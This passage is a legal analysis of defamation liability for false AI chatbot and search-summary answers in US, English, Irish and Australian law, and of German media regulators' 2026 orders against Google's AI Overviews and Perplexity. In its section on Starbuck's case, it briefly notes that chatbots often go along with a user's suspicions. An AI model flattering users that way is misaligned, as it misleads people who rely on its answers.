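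Companies could also argue that a chatbot only remixes what other people have written. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* rejects this argument where the claimant can prove that the falsehood did not exist before the chatbot produced it. The article also draws on law professor Eugene Volokh, whose *Large Libel Models? Liability for AI Output* (2023) shaped much of the American debate. Volokh points out that people also speak by rearranging words they have come across.

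A more unusual theory is that the chatbot itself could be the "other" content provider, which would leave the company immune. Reason quotes Volokh's objection that immunity would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone". The theory also fits poorly with the statute, which defines a content provider as a "person or entity". Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, doesn't think it protects content that ChatGPT creates.

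Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley also reject blanket immunity in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), but they think much depends on each system's technical design. They want courts to consider which designs their rulings would encourage. For example, a rule that protects quotation but not paraphrase would encourage designs that show extracts. That would probably reduce invented claims, but it would also increase copying of the newspapers' text.

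AI companies have been hesitant to use Section 230. Fortune (2025) reported that Character.AI, a chatbot company facing a lawsuit over harm to a user, hadn't pleaded it. Google didn't rely on it either when it asked a Delaware court to dismiss a defamation claim over its AI tools. No appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers an AI assistant's answer.

Congress could settle the question, but past attempts have stalled. Fortune reports that a 2023 bill by Senator Josh Hawley to exclude generative AI from Section 230 failed. In December 2025, ten senators from both parties introduced the *Sunset Section 230 Act*, which went to the commerce committee. A draft AI law by Senator Marsha Blackburn would repeal Section 230 after two years, according to Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*. Neither proposal appears to have become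 law by early December 2026. Repeal would change little for an invented conviction, which Section 230 probably doesn't cover, but it would matter much more for quotations and links.

### What must a US claimant prove?

The details of defamation law vary by state, but a claimant must generally show that the defendant communicated a false and damaging statement of fact about them to someone else, that the defendant was at fault, and that the claimant suffered harm. Some states presume harm for especially serious accusations, such as committing a crime.

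The required fault depends on who is suing. A private person generally has to prove at least negligence, meaning that the defendant didn't take reasonable care. Public officials and public figures have to prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, not that the defendant bore them ill will.

The Supreme Court introduced this rule in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a case brought by an elected city commissioner in Alabama. The councillor holds a similar office, and a fraud conviction bears directly on fitness for it, so the rule would almost certainly apply. The rule also requires clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than is usual in civil cases.

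### Why Walters lost in Georgia

The best-known AI defamation case concerned a summary of a legal document. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), Frederick Riehl, a journalist for AmmoLand.com, asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint in a real lawsuit against the attorney general of Washington state. ChatGPT answered that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun-rights foundation. Lambert notes that Walters wasn't a party to that lawsuit. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, where the court at first refused to dismiss his claim. Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, after the parties had exchanged evidence.

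Cason gave three reasons, each enough to defeat the claim. One was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position couldn't have taken the answer as fact, because Riehl had seen several warnings, knew ChatGPT's limits and concluded that the accusation was false before doing anything with it.

This reason is convincing when applied to Riehl but risky as a general rule. In *Large Libel Models*, a collection of his posts published by Reason, Volokh argues that a statement can be defamatory even if readers realise there is a considerable risk of error. Many people who read a doubtful report of the councillor's conviction will still think it probably contains some truth.

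The court also found no fault under either negligence or actual malice. There was no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this particular answer would probably be false. OpenAI's expert described the company's efforts to reduce errors, and Walters offered no expert evidence to counter this. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, reads the ruling as implying that steps against hallucination always rule out actual malice. Such a rule would be too generous, because a company can work hard to reduce errors in general and still ignore a letter about a specific one.

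Finally, Walters couldn't show any damages that the law would compensate. As Tedone notes, there was little evidence that the accusation had reached anyone besides Riehl. Quinn Emanuel thinks the case suggests that developers with clear warnings and strong precautions may have a good defence. That may be right, but few claimants will have facts as unfavourable as Walters did, with a single reader who didn't believe the accusation. The ruling also comes from a trial court and doesn't bind other courts.

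### Unknown readers and unproven warnings

Two later courts have let claims against Google proceed. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams (2026) refused in July to dismiss a Delaware suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck. Starbuck lists 22 false statements made by Google's AI tools between August and October 2025, including accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. He had also sued Meta over its AI in April 2025. They settled that August without a ruling, and he became an adviser to Meta on AI bias.

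Google argued that Starbuck hadn't identified anyone who received the 22 statements. Starbuck pointed to two people who had asked him about similar accusations. He also cited a figure, generated by Google's AI, of 2,843,917 users who had allegedly received falsehoods about him. Google objected that Starbuck couldn't accuse the AI of constantly inventing things and then rely on its output. Adams accepted the figure because a Delaware court at this stage asks only whether a claim is conceivable.

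The figure is unlikely to carry much weight later, because a language model can produce a precise number without access to any record of who saw what. Google's logs would be much better evidence, and Starbuck can now ask for them.

Google also relied on *Walters* and its own warnings. Adams replied that *Walters* had depended on evidence about what one user saw, whereas the Delaware court had no evidence of who saw which warning. Delaware law also doesn't require the recipient to have believed the accusation. So a provider may still win because of a warning, but in Delaware it probably has to prove first that the reader saw it.

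The other case comes from a federal court in Illinois, where claims must be plausible and not just conceivable. James Keene, whose work for the FBI inspired the television series *Black Bird*, sued over AI Overviews stating that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. One overview cited a Wikipedia article that, according to Keene, contained no such claim. The details resemble those of Larry Hall, the prisoner from whom Keene tried to obtain a confession, so Google's system may have combined information about the two men. If so, the error is very similar to the one about the councillor.

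Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case proceed in September 2026. Google had argued that its overviews were starting points for research, not statements of fact. Durkin considered whether a warning had appeared at all to be a disputed fact. Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October, and Google hadn't responded by the time of the report.

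### How can a company be at fault if nobody chose the words?

Actual malice depends on the state of mind of the AI company, not of the AI. No employee of Google or OpenAI decides to accuse the councillor, so the company's knowledge of the falsehood has to come from somewhere else, and the most promising source is a complaint. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, argues that continuing to publish a falsehood after the company's staff know about it might be enough for actual malice.

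Starbuck says he wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements. Neither side gave the court the letters, so Adams didn't know which falsehoods they mentioned. Starbuck will also have to show that the people responsible for the publication acted with actual malice. Google argued that its lawyers weren't responsible for it, but Adams wouldn't rule them out without evidence, partly because running an AI tool is a team effort.

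Keene alleges in his complaint that he first complained to Google in May 2025, that Google apologised privately for an unknown error, and that false statements continued until late September 2026. But the later statements differ from the early ones. An overview from September 2026 called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin", which he denies. Google would not have learned that this description was false from a complaint about an invented murder conviction.

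The councillor would face the same problem if they reported the false conviction and the assistant said a month later that they had taken bribes. The first complaint would prove that Google knew its system had made a mistake about the councillor, but not that it knew about the bribery claim. Walters argued that OpenAI knew its model made things up, and the court didn't accept such general knowledge as actual malice. A careful claimant would report each false claim separately and ask for confirmation that a person had read the report.

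Starbuck has another theory, based on a statement Google's AI allegedly gave Starbuck that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses this use of a chatbot's output as evidence against its maker. Adams called the theory sensational but let it stand until the parties have exchanged evidence. It is probably the weakest part of the case, because chatbots often go along with a user's suspicions, and a model's account of why its makers designed it a certain way is weaker evidence of their intent than their emails would be.

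Private claimants can also sue over negligent design, because they usually need to prove only negligence. In *Large Libel Models?*, Volokh compares this to a claim over a badly designed product, where the question is whether the company could have used a reasonable alternative that would have prevented the harm. One of his examples is software that checks whether a quotation in an answer exists. A news assistant could likewise check "convicted" against the two articles it had just retrieved, but an assistant that answers from memory has no retrieved articles to use.

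Such claims can become expensive. Goldman's blog warns that once courts refer to industry standards, the parties will argue about what the industry is, what its standards are and whether the defendant should have done better. Walters lost on this point partly because he had no expert, so a claimant who cannot afford one may lose even if the defendant could have checked the statement at little cost.

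In *Bouck*, Meta said that no human had looked at the fraudulent advertisements because its review was automated. The judge found this "confounding", since Meta had chosen to automate the review. Eric Goldman's blog criticises him for passing over the difficult question of when a machine knows something. In a negligence claim, a court can largely avoid that question by asking whether the decision to automate was careful. For actual malice, however, the Supreme Court requires that the defendant really had serious doubts about the truth, and a failure to investigate isn't enough. Bad design alone would therefore probably not establish actual malice in the councillor's case.

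In *Prof. John Goldberg (Harvard) on "Large Libel Models"*, Volokh reports that Harvard law professor John Goldberg agrees with him that AI companies are much more exposed to defamation claims than traditional platforms, but considers the prospects for liability less grim than Volokh does. Later cases support the first point more clearly than the second. Claims are getting past the early stages, but no US court appears to have ordered an AI company to pay damages for a defamatory answer.

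### A claimant with lost customers

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, may have a better chance than the people described so far. Its complaint alleges that AI Overviews falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing the company, and that none of the linked pages mentioned such a lawsuit. One customer allegedly mentioned the overview and cancelled a $150,000 contract, even though Wolf River's chief executive had explained that the claim was false.

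According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), Wolf River's case is considerably stronger than earlier ones because Wolf River appears to be a private claimant with evidence of financial loss. The size of the loss is less clear. Wolf River's lawyers put it at $24.7 million for 2024 in a letter to Google, and later estimated total damages at $110 million to $210 million.

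In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to state court because Google had missed the 30-day deadline for moving it. The decision did not address the merits of the claim, and no later ruling appears to have been published. A councillor would find it harder to produce evidence comparable to cancelled contracts, because it would be difficult to prove that an AI answer had caused an election defeat.

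### Answers that overstate a published document

The US cases closest to a dispute over an inaccurate news summary are Sergii Grybniak's two lawsuits against Google and X. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had accused Grybniak of fraud and of selling crypto tokens without registration. A court ruled against him on registration but left the fraud allegations for trial. He then settled without admitting anything.

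According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), Google's AI and Grok answered that a federal court had found Grybniak responsible for fraud or deception. The SEC did accuse him of fraud, so the answers turned an accusation into a court's finding. Newspapers often face claims of this kind, but these seem to be the first such claims in the United States over AI answers. Grybniak says the answers continued after he reported them.

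Google and X have a better defence against Grybniak than they would have against the councillor. US law tolerates small inaccuracies if the statement is substantially true, and Grybniak's settlement included two provisions of securities law that cover negligent misstatements. Readers who learned the full story might not think much better of him, but they would certainly think better of the councillor if they learned of the exoneration in court.

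In *Battle v. Microsoft*, by contrast, the error was almost the same as the one about the councillor. Microsoft's Bing combined information about Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, with the criminal record of a man with a nearly identical name. A federal court in Maryland sent the dispute to arbitration in 2024, so the case produced no public ruling on whether Microsoft was liable.

### England: no fault, but serious harm

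English law doesn't require a claimant to prove that the publisher was careless, and the defendant has to prove that a damaging statement is true. The claimant's main obstacle is section 1 of the Defamation Act 2013, under which a statement is defamatory only if it has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to the claimant's reputation.

Tedone thinks a claimant would struggle if, as in *Walters*, the only reader recognised the falsehood. The councillor's position is somewhat better because the resident may believe the answer. If the resident repeats it at a public meeting just before an election, one answer could do serious harm. But the councillor would need evidence of that chain of events.

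The councillor would also have to show that the provider published the sentence. In *Metropolitan International Schools v Designtechnica* (2009), the High Court held that Google hadn't published a defamatory extract in its search results, because the extract appeared automatically in response to a user's search and nobody at Google had chosen the words. A provider could say the same about an AI answer. However, Google had taken the extract from somebody else's web page, while the sentence about the councillor has no other author. Tedone regards the identity of the publisher as one of the hardest questions English courts will have to answer.

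**The website operator's defence.** Section 5 of the 2013 Act gives a website operator a defence if it can show that somebody else posted the statement. The claimant can defeat the defence by showing that they couldn't identify the poster and that the operator didn't respond properly to a notice of complaint. This procedure suits a discussion forum but not an assistant, because no user posted the assistant's false sentence. If the resident copied the answer into a local forum, the forum's operator could use section 5, but the assistant's provider probably couldn't.

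### Ireland and Australia

One Irish claim concerns automated news more directly than any of the American ones. The broadcaster Dave Fanning sued Microsoft and the website BNN Breaking in the Irish High Court after Microsoft's news portal MSN showed his photograph with an article about another broadcaster's trial for alleged sexual misconduct. BNN used AI to rewrite other outlets' reporting. The false accusation came from pairing his photograph with the article, so a ruling might have little bearing on sentences that an assistant writes itself.

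Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire in Victoria, Australia, had almost the same complaint as the councillor. ChatGPT said he had gone to prison for bribery, when he had helped to expose the bribery. His lawyers threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023, but he later dropped the matter, and no court ruled on it.

More recently, a Google summary wrongly named a graphic designer as the alleged murderer of a child killed in 1970, according to the Australian university UTS (2026). The designer had illustrated a 2025 Sydney Morning Herald article about the killing, and the newspaper had credited the work accurately. Google quickly corrected the summary.

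### Why the councillor might win in Munich and lose in Georgia

The Munich court ordered Google to stop making false claims, and it did not consider whether Google had been careless or whether the publishers had lost money. The Georgia court, by contrast, was deciding whether OpenAI owed damages for something that had already happened. The table shows how both approaches, and English law, would apply to the answer about the councillor.

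| | Injunction in Munich | Claim in England | Damages in Georgia |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fault** | Not required | Not required of a publisher | Actual malice, with clear and convincing evidence |
| **Truth** | The provider must show that the conviction is real | The provider must prove that the conviction is real | The councillor must prove that it is false |
| **Harm** | The claim must be damaging, but no proof of loss is necessary | Serious harm to reputation | Compensable harm, unless the law presumes it |
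| **General warnings** | Didn't help Google | May affect what readers understand | Helped OpenAI |

Suppose again that the resident receives the false answer on Monday and the councillor reports it on Wednesday. In Munich, the councillor can get an injunction unless the provider signs a binding undertaking. In Georgia, a claim over Monday's answer would probably fail because nobody at the company knew about it. If the assistant still gives voters the same answer a month later, the councillor has a much stronger case for actual malice, provided the report reached the people who could have stopped it.

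Even then, a Georgia court would be unlikely to grant the councillor the kind of order against future speech that the Munich publishers obtained within months. US courts treat such an order as a prior restraint, which the First Amendment permits only in narrow circumstances. Some will forbid a defendant to repeat a statement after a final judgment that it is false and defamatory, but they rarely do so before then.

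The law explains only part of the difference between the two results. Google showed its overviews to people who searched for the publishers' name, while ChatGPT gave its answer to one journalist who didn't believe it. The publishers might also have done better than the councillor in Georgia, because a court could have treated them as private claimants who needed to prove only negligence.

The councillor also couldn't count on enforcing a German judgment in the United States. Under the SPEECH Act of 2010, US courts don't enforce foreign defamation judgments that conflict with the First Amendment or Section 230. This may make little difference to a company with business in Germany, because the German court can collect its fines there.

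## Can media regulators treat an assistant as a content provider?

If an assistant gives a voter the wrong polling hours, the voter probably has no legal claim, so only a public authority is likely to act. In Germany that could be one of the 14 state media authorities, which supervise private broadcasting and online media and are independent of the government. On 14 July 2026 their joint Commission for Licensing and Supervision (ZAK) announced decisions against Google and Perplexity. The Google decision concerned AI Overviews. The Perplexity decision concerned the company's chatbot and its AI-based news feature, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commission on Licensing and Supervision issued decision finding German media law applicable* (2026).

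The ZAK's chairman, Thorsten Schmiege, said in a statement quoted by The Decoder that "AI search engines and chatbots are content providers." But the duties the two companies had reportedly broken were those of intermediaries.

### What the regulators decided

Reports differ on which authorities ran the proceedings. heise online's *AI Overviews*, relying on the weekly Die Zeit, named the authorities of Berlin-Brandenburg and North Rhine-Westphalia. Writing after the decisions, Hartung says in *Auch die KI hat ihre Grenzen* that the Berlin-Brandenburg authority spent five months on Perplexity, while the authority for Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein dealt with Google. Google's German headquarters is in Hamburg, so Hartung is probably right about who finished that case. The ZAK decides for all 14 authorities, but the responsible authority issues the order, and this affects which administrative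 court would hear a challenge.

| | Google's AI Overviews | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| **Text of the answers** | Google's own content | Perplexity's own content |
| **Choice of links** | Activity of a media intermediary | Activity of a media intermediary |
| **Information on how the service selects content** | Inadequate | Missing |
| **Contact in Germany for official documents** | No breach reported | Missing |
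| **Discrimination against journalism** | Yes | No, according to The Decoder; yes, according to Hartung |

The Decoder is more likely than Hartung to be right on the last point, because it lists the findings for each company separately, while Hartung summarises them together. The Decoder also reports that both companies violated Section 109 of the State Media Treaty, but that section only gives the authorities their enforcement powers. The duties are in Sections 92 to 94.

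According to Hartung, the orders require the companies to stop hindering providers of journalism, publish the missing information and name a contact. The companies had one month to challenge them in court. A lawsuit normally suspends an administrative order in Germany, but the ZAK made these orders immediately enforceable, so they remain in force unless a court suspends them. No lawsuit by either company appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

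### Three roles under the State Media Treaty

The State Media Treaty uses the term "telemedia" for nearly all online services that are neither broadcasting nor telecommunications. A newspaper's website, a search engine and a chatbot are all telemedia, but their duties depend on what they do.

A provider of its own content doesn't need a licence. It must publish its name and address and obey the general law, but the treaty doesn't require its statements to be accurate.

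Providers of a **journalistic-editorial offering** have stricter duties. Universität Greifswald's *Telemedien* (2026), a set of lecture notes, describes this as an offering that someone has produced under their own editorial responsibility, with the online press as the classic example. Section 19 requires providers to check the content, origin and truth of news before publication, with the care the circumstances demand. They must also publish replies from people they report on.

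A **media intermediary** gathers and selects journalism by others and presents it to the public without combining it into one offering of its own. If it has at least a million monthly users in Germany, it must name a contact there (Section 92). It must also explain, in understandable language, the main criteria by which it selects and presents content, and how it weights them (Section 93). Section 94 forbids it from discriminating against journalistic offerings whose visibility it strongly influences.

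The answer about the councillor easily fits the first description. The links to the two newspaper articles fit the third, at least if they offer further reading. It is harder to say whether the answer could also count as journalism. This matters because, if Section 19 applied, a regulator could object that the provider hadn't checked the closing time of the polling stations. If it doesn't apply, the wrong time is probably lawful.

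### Could a generated answer be journalism?

Section 19 covers commercial services that regularly contain news or political information, provided they are journalistic and editorial in form. It doesn't mention human review. To decide whether a service is journalistic and editorial in form, German courts consider, among other things, whether it selects topics for their public relevance, keeps up with events, works professionally and aims to contribute to public debate.

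A chatbot does some of this, but when the resident asks how the councillor's case ended, she has chosen the subject and no editor has taken responsibility for the reply. EU lawmakers also gave weight to human review in the AI Act. Hartung notes that since 2 August 2026 companies have had to label certain AI-generated content, but not text that a human has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. Oster and Busch consider the Act's rule on texts about matters of public interest badly drafted, and want guidelines on what it means for AI search engines.

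Perplexity's news page comes closer to journalism. It offers news before the user has asked a question, so Perplexity must choose the subjects, as a newspaper does for its front page. If Perplexity's staff pick or review the stories, Section 19 could well apply. If software picks them without human review, a court would have to decide whether something can be "editorial" without a human editor. The purpose of Section 19 supports applying it even then, because readers rely on a news page's accuracy no matter who or what wrote it.

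Under Section 23 of the treaty, classifying a service as journalistic telemedia also exempts it from much of data-protection law. If a page carrying a false report about the councillor counted as journalism, the councillor would gain a right of reply but might lose the right to have the data corrected under the GDPR. Regulators therefore have a reason not to classify a service as journalism merely to make it more careful.

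### Own content and the diversity rules

Sections 93 and 94 protect other people's journalism when an intermediary selects and presents it. They don't apply to an answer that counts as the provider's own content, because it presents nobody else's journalism. Classifying the answer this way makes the provider liable for the sentence about the councillor but exempts that sentence from the diversity duties. If nobody reviews the text, the duties of journalism don't apply either.

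The diversity duties can still apply to the links, as Oster and Busch argue, but how far this helps depends on the design of the answer. Take the region with three newspapers, A, B and C, and suppose that C alone reported the councillor's acquittal in detail. An assistant uses C's report to write a correct answer, which it could present in three ways:

1. With links to all three newspapers. The provider is an intermediary for the links and must explain how it chooses and orders them.
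2. With a link only to A, which covered the acquittal in two lines. The provider is still an intermediary, and C can ask whether the selection criteria unfairly put it at a disadvantage.
3. With no links. The answer presents no journalism by others, so on a strict reading neither Section 93 nor Section 94 applies.

The version without links is the worst for C, which did the reporting but is not mentioned and gets no visitors. The provider also has the fewest duties in this version, so a company could avoid the diversity rules by giving its sources less credit. Companies have other reasons to show links, as Google's recent changes suggest, but the protection of media pluralism shouldn't depend on those reasons.

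A court could close the gap by reading the definition of a media intermediary more broadly. An assistant that retrieves and summarises three reports has gathered and selected other people's journalism, and arguably presents it in altered form. This reading serves the purpose of the rules, but it is hard to reconcile with the regulators' view that the text is the provider's own content and not redistributed material. A text that merges three reports also looks a lot like a combined offering, which the definition excludes.

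The treaty has separate rules for what it calls media platforms, which are services that combine journalism into one offering. Lawmakers wrote these rules mainly for cable networks and television interfaces. A news page with a fixed range of partner newspapers might fall under them, but a chatbot that draws on the open web probably wouldn't.

The mixture of roles also explains why the press reported the July decisions in opposite terms, with each report describing half of the result. Hartung wrote that the regulators had classed makers of AI-generated content as intermediaries for the first time, while The Decoder wrote that they had classed AI search engines and chatbots as content providers. Schmiege told Hartung that the applicable rules depend on how a service uses AI and that regulators must examine each case. That is a fair account of the law, but case-by-case review makes it hard for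 a company to know its duties before it launches a product.

### How own content became evidence of discrimination

The regulators treated AI Overviews as Google's own content but still applied the diversity rules to Google. Google Search as a whole is a media intermediary because it lists articles by newspapers and broadcasters. According to The Decoder, the regulators objected that AI Overviews appear above those results and push the links down, especially links to journalism. They regarded this as prohibited discrimination because the overview is Google's own content and not a neutral search result.

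Section 94 recognises two forms of discrimination. In the first, an intermediary systematically departs from its published criteria without good reason. In the second, the criteria themselves unfairly and systematically hinder journalistic offerings. The first would be hard to prove here, since Google can publish a criterion that puts overviews first and then follow it. The regulators' theory fits the second better.

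Google could reply that an overview moves newspapers A, B and C down the page by the same distance, so it doesn't discriminate against any of them. This argument isn't convincing if the newspapers are compared with Google rather than with each other. It also doesn't address the second form, hindering, which doesn't require that a rival newspaper benefit.

The word "unfairly" gives Google more room to argue, because it requires weighing the harm to journalism against the benefit to users. Agarwal and Sen's experiment supports the regulators, since overviews reduced clicks to websites without making users more satisfied. Google's best evidence may be that Xu and colleagues seldom saw overviews for political searches in the United States. If German figures are similar, Google can argue that it doesn't systematically hinder political journalism.

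Normally, only the affected provider of journalism can bring a breach of Section 94 to the authority, which may act on its own initiative only in obvious cases. Unless a publisher had complained, the regulators would have had to treat Google's breach as obvious, and a court may hesitate to accept that it was obvious when the decision was the first of its kind.

The Decoder argues that the same concerns should in theory apply to Perplexity, because the two services work in much the same way. But the regulators' theory depends on the provider's own text pushing down a list of other people's content, and Perplexity shows only the generated answer and its sources. To prove discrimination, the authority would have to show that Perplexity chooses those sources unfairly, for example by regularly passing over newspaper C. A service that replaces the results page may therefore send newspapers fewer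 readers, yet it is safer under Section 94 than one that puts an answer on top of the page.

It is also unclear what Google would have to change. It could move overviews below the first few links to journalism. The Decoder doubts that moving links up would achieve much, since people rarely open a source once they think they have their answer. It also regards Google's "Preferred Sources" feature, which lets users choose outlets they want to see more often, as a token gesture, because few people will maintain such a list. The managing director of Corint Media, which manages publishers' rights, is more hopeful and told Hartung that the decisions could help stop traditional media from being displaced. Corint's clients would profit from that, so this view isn't independent evidence.

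### Can Germany supervise a service based in Ireland?

Google's most serious objection to the German orders, which has already succeeded once, is that it offers its search engine in the EU through an Irish company. Under the EU's e-Commerce Directive, an online service generally has to follow the rules of the member state where its provider is established, and other member states may not restrict it for reasons within the field that the directive coordinates.

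In *Google Ireland* (2023), the CJEU considered an Austrian law that required large communication platforms, wherever they were based, to set up procedures for reporting illegal content. Austria's media regulator formally declared that the law applied to Google, Meta and TikTok, which all have Irish subsidiaries, and the companies objected. The CJEU held that a member state may make an exception only for a particular service, under strict conditions, and can't impose general and abstract duties on a whole category of services based elsewhere in the EU. The ZAK, like the Austrian regulator, addressed its orders to particular companies, but in both cases the underlying duties come from a general law.

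The German states can still argue that Article 1(6) of the directive leaves national measures to defend pluralism unaffected, a point Austria's case didn't resolve. The stated purpose of Sections 93 and 94 is to secure diversity of opinion, so they fit this clause much better than Austria's procedure for reporting illegal posts. But the clause only covers measures taken "in the respect of Community law", so Google can argue that the states must still observe the free movement of services. The CJEU would have to decide how much freedom the clause gives the states.

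Perplexity is an American company, and the rule protects only providers established in an EU member state. Perplexity therefore can't use it unless it runs its service from another member state. This makes the regulators' jurisdiction more secure over Perplexity than over Google, although their discrimination finding has a better basis against Google.

Under Section 1 of the State Media Treaty, the general rules for telemedia apply to providers established in Germany, whereas the rules for media intermediaries apply to any service that targets users in Germany. If a company based abroad were only a content provider, few of the treaty's duties would apply to it. This is probably one reason why the July orders rely on the duties of intermediaries.

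The Digital Services Act (DSA) fully harmonises the rules for intermediary services. According to recital 9, member states should not add national requirements on matters the DSA covers, but they may apply national laws that pursue other legitimate public interests. Google can argue that media pluralism is not an "other" interest, because Article 34 already requires very large search engines to assess risks to pluralism. The states can answer that Article 34 treats pluralism only as a systemic risk. It doesn't protect newspaper C from unfair treatment, and it doesn't apply to smaller assistants such as Perplexity.

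The objections have different force depending on the label:

| | Text as own content | Links as an intermediary's selection |
|---|---|---|
| **Does the treaty claim to cover a foreign provider?** | Generally not | Yes, if it targets users in Germany |
| **Could the DSA displace the German rule?** | Not if the text falls outside the DSA | Possibly |
| **Does the country-of-establishment rule help Google?** | Yes | Yes, unless the pluralism clause applies |

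Either label leaves the regulators open to objections. If they call the service a content provider, they avoid the DSA but lose the treaty rules that reach companies abroad. They can use those rules if they call it an intermediary, but then they have to explain why the DSA permits them. Their mixed approach combines the advantages of both labels by treating the text and the links separately. This is legally possible because the two are different things, but it works only if a court agrees to separate them.

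### The regulators and the Commission

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine about seven weeks after the ZAK's announcement. The designation doesn't directly contradict the ZAK's decisions, because those decisions didn't concern ChatGPT and the Commission didn't say whose content ChatGPT's answers are. A conflict would arise if both authorities wanted to influence the same choice of sources.

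Suppose Google proposes to reduce false answers about elections by drawing on fewer, more authoritative outlets, and the Commission accepts this as a way to reduce a systemic risk. In the councillor's region, overviews would then link mostly to newspaper A. The ZAK could regard the same criterion as unfair to C under Section 94. Google could then satisfy both authorities only by reducing errors some other way. Only the Commission may enforce the DSA's special duties for very large services, and a German authority may not apply national law in a way that undermines an EU decision. The ZAK would therefore probably have to limit itself to demands that the Commission hadn't already addressed, such as an explanation in German of how Google selects local news.

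The states' resistance to central supervision has a constitutional background. German media regulators must be independent of the government so that politicians cannot influence reporting, whereas the Commission is an executive body that also proposes laws and negotiates with governments. The same concern came up when the federal government planned how to enforce the AI Act. In a statement from the state chancellery of Rhineland-Palatinate, the states quoted the media authorities' demand for a separate supervisor for private media, because no existing market-surveillance body in that field was independent of the state.

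This is a good reason to keep the Commission from judging the content of news answers. It is a weaker objection to rules about contact details or ranking criteria, which require little judgement about content. Oster and Busch want the authorities that enforce the AI Act to coordinate with media regulators, and want those regulators' powers to cover AI search providers that don't count as journalistic. Otherwise, there might be nobody with expertise in media law overseeing a company like Perplexity.

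### What the draft Digital Media State Treaty would change

The states are revising their media law in two parts. Part 1, which matters less for assistants, is further along. The heads of the state governments agreed on Part 1 on 25 June 2026 (DGKorff, 2026, *Digitale Medien-Staatsvertrag*). They plan to sign it by January 2027 and bring it into force on 1 August 2027, if every state ratifies it.

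Part 1 mainly implements EU law. According to a document of the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, Berlin's state parliament, it gives the media authorities powers to supervise duties under the European Media Freedom Act, the AI Act and the EU's rules on political advertising. It also regulates the authorities' own use of AI tools for supervision. With these powers, a media authority might check whether a news page labels its AI-generated texts. But Part 1 doesn't settle whether an assistant is a content provider or an intermediary.

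Part 2 is more ambitious. The states' joint Broadcasting Commission adopted key points in October 2025. *Broadcasting Commission publishes key points for new state digital media treaty* (Meese, 2025) lists the funding of journalism and diversity of opinion among their aims. On 16 September 2026, the Commission approved a draft for public consultation. taz's *Staatsvertrag zu KI-Plattformen* (2026) reported that the states want to regulate providers of AI-based information systems. The government of North Rhine-Westphalia (Landesregierung NRW) has told its parliament that Part 2 is meant to address AI services as relevant to media and public opinion.

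DGKorff describes the main idea as a shift from the old media categories to a service's importance in forming opinion. This could be the most useful change for assistants. At present, special duties apply only if a regulator shows that an answer is journalism or that the links make the provider an intermediary. If duties depended on a service's influence, an assistant that answers millions of questions about politics could have them even if no human reviews the text and it shows no links.

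The most concrete proposals published so far suit social networks better than chatbots. Menschen Machen Medien's *Neue Regeln für große Plattformen* (2026), an article in the media magazine of the trade union ver.di, describes two of them:

- Platforms would have to allow links to journalism free of charge, including links to paid articles, and could not make posts less visible because they contain such links. This helps a newspaper that posts its articles on Instagram. It does little for a newspaper whose article a chatbot has summarised, because the newspaper hasn't posted anything there.
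- At least one in five recommendations in a personal feed would have to lead to an offering with "public value" status, which recognises extra investment in things such as news, local information and editorial staff. The states haven't settled the exact quota, and users could switch it off. The article names Google Discover, Google's news feed, as an example of a service the plans would affect. Perplexity's news page might also qualify as a feed if it recommends stories to individual users. An answer to the resident's question is not a feed in the ordinary sense.

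The quota would also require regulators to decide which outlets deserve more visibility. Under the draft, public broadcasters would qualify automatically, and the states are still discussing whether digital newspapers that accept the German Press Council's code should too. Jörg Frederik Ferreau, a media lawyer, objects that such outlets don't necessarily make the extra investment, and that automatic status could violate the constitutional guarantee of equal treatment. Jan Christopher Kalbhenn, another media-law expert, supports testing the quota and points out that the criteria are quantitative and don't depend on an outlet's politics.

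According to Menschen Machen Medien's *Medienaufsicht regelt* (2026), the draft would also transfer decision-making powers to the heads of the state media authorities and make the existing commissions for youth protection and media concentration advisory. Decisions might come faster, but critics have already objected to the arrangement.

A new treaty can't remove the objections based on EU law, since the states have no power to change the e-Commerce Directive or the DSA. A broader set of duties for AI services would resemble the Austrian law more closely, unless the states tied each duty tightly to media pluralism. EU law also requires member states to notify the Commission of draft rules for online services before adopting them, so the Commission will be able to comment on Germany's plans for assistants, some of which it already supervises.

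## Do media-pluralism rules reach assistants, and what has been proposed where they do not?

The German media authorities relied on a state treaty whose reach over companies based elsewhere in the EU is uncertain. The EU adopted its own media law, the European Media Freedom Act, in April 2024, and most of it has applied in every member state since August 2025. Lawmakers wrote it mainly to protect newsrooms from governments, owners and large platforms, and very little of it restricts what an assistant can do with the news.

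### The Media Freedom Act, provision by provision

Article 3 gives the public a right of access to "a plurality of editorially independent media content", but only member states have to respect this right and create the conditions for it. If an assistant always drew on the same newspaper, a resident couldn't use Article 3 against the provider. In spring 2025, heise online's *Fewer clicks on the web?* reported that the Commission was examining AI Overviews under the Act. It added that platform operators must guarantee access to diverse media, which the wording of Article 3 doesn't support.

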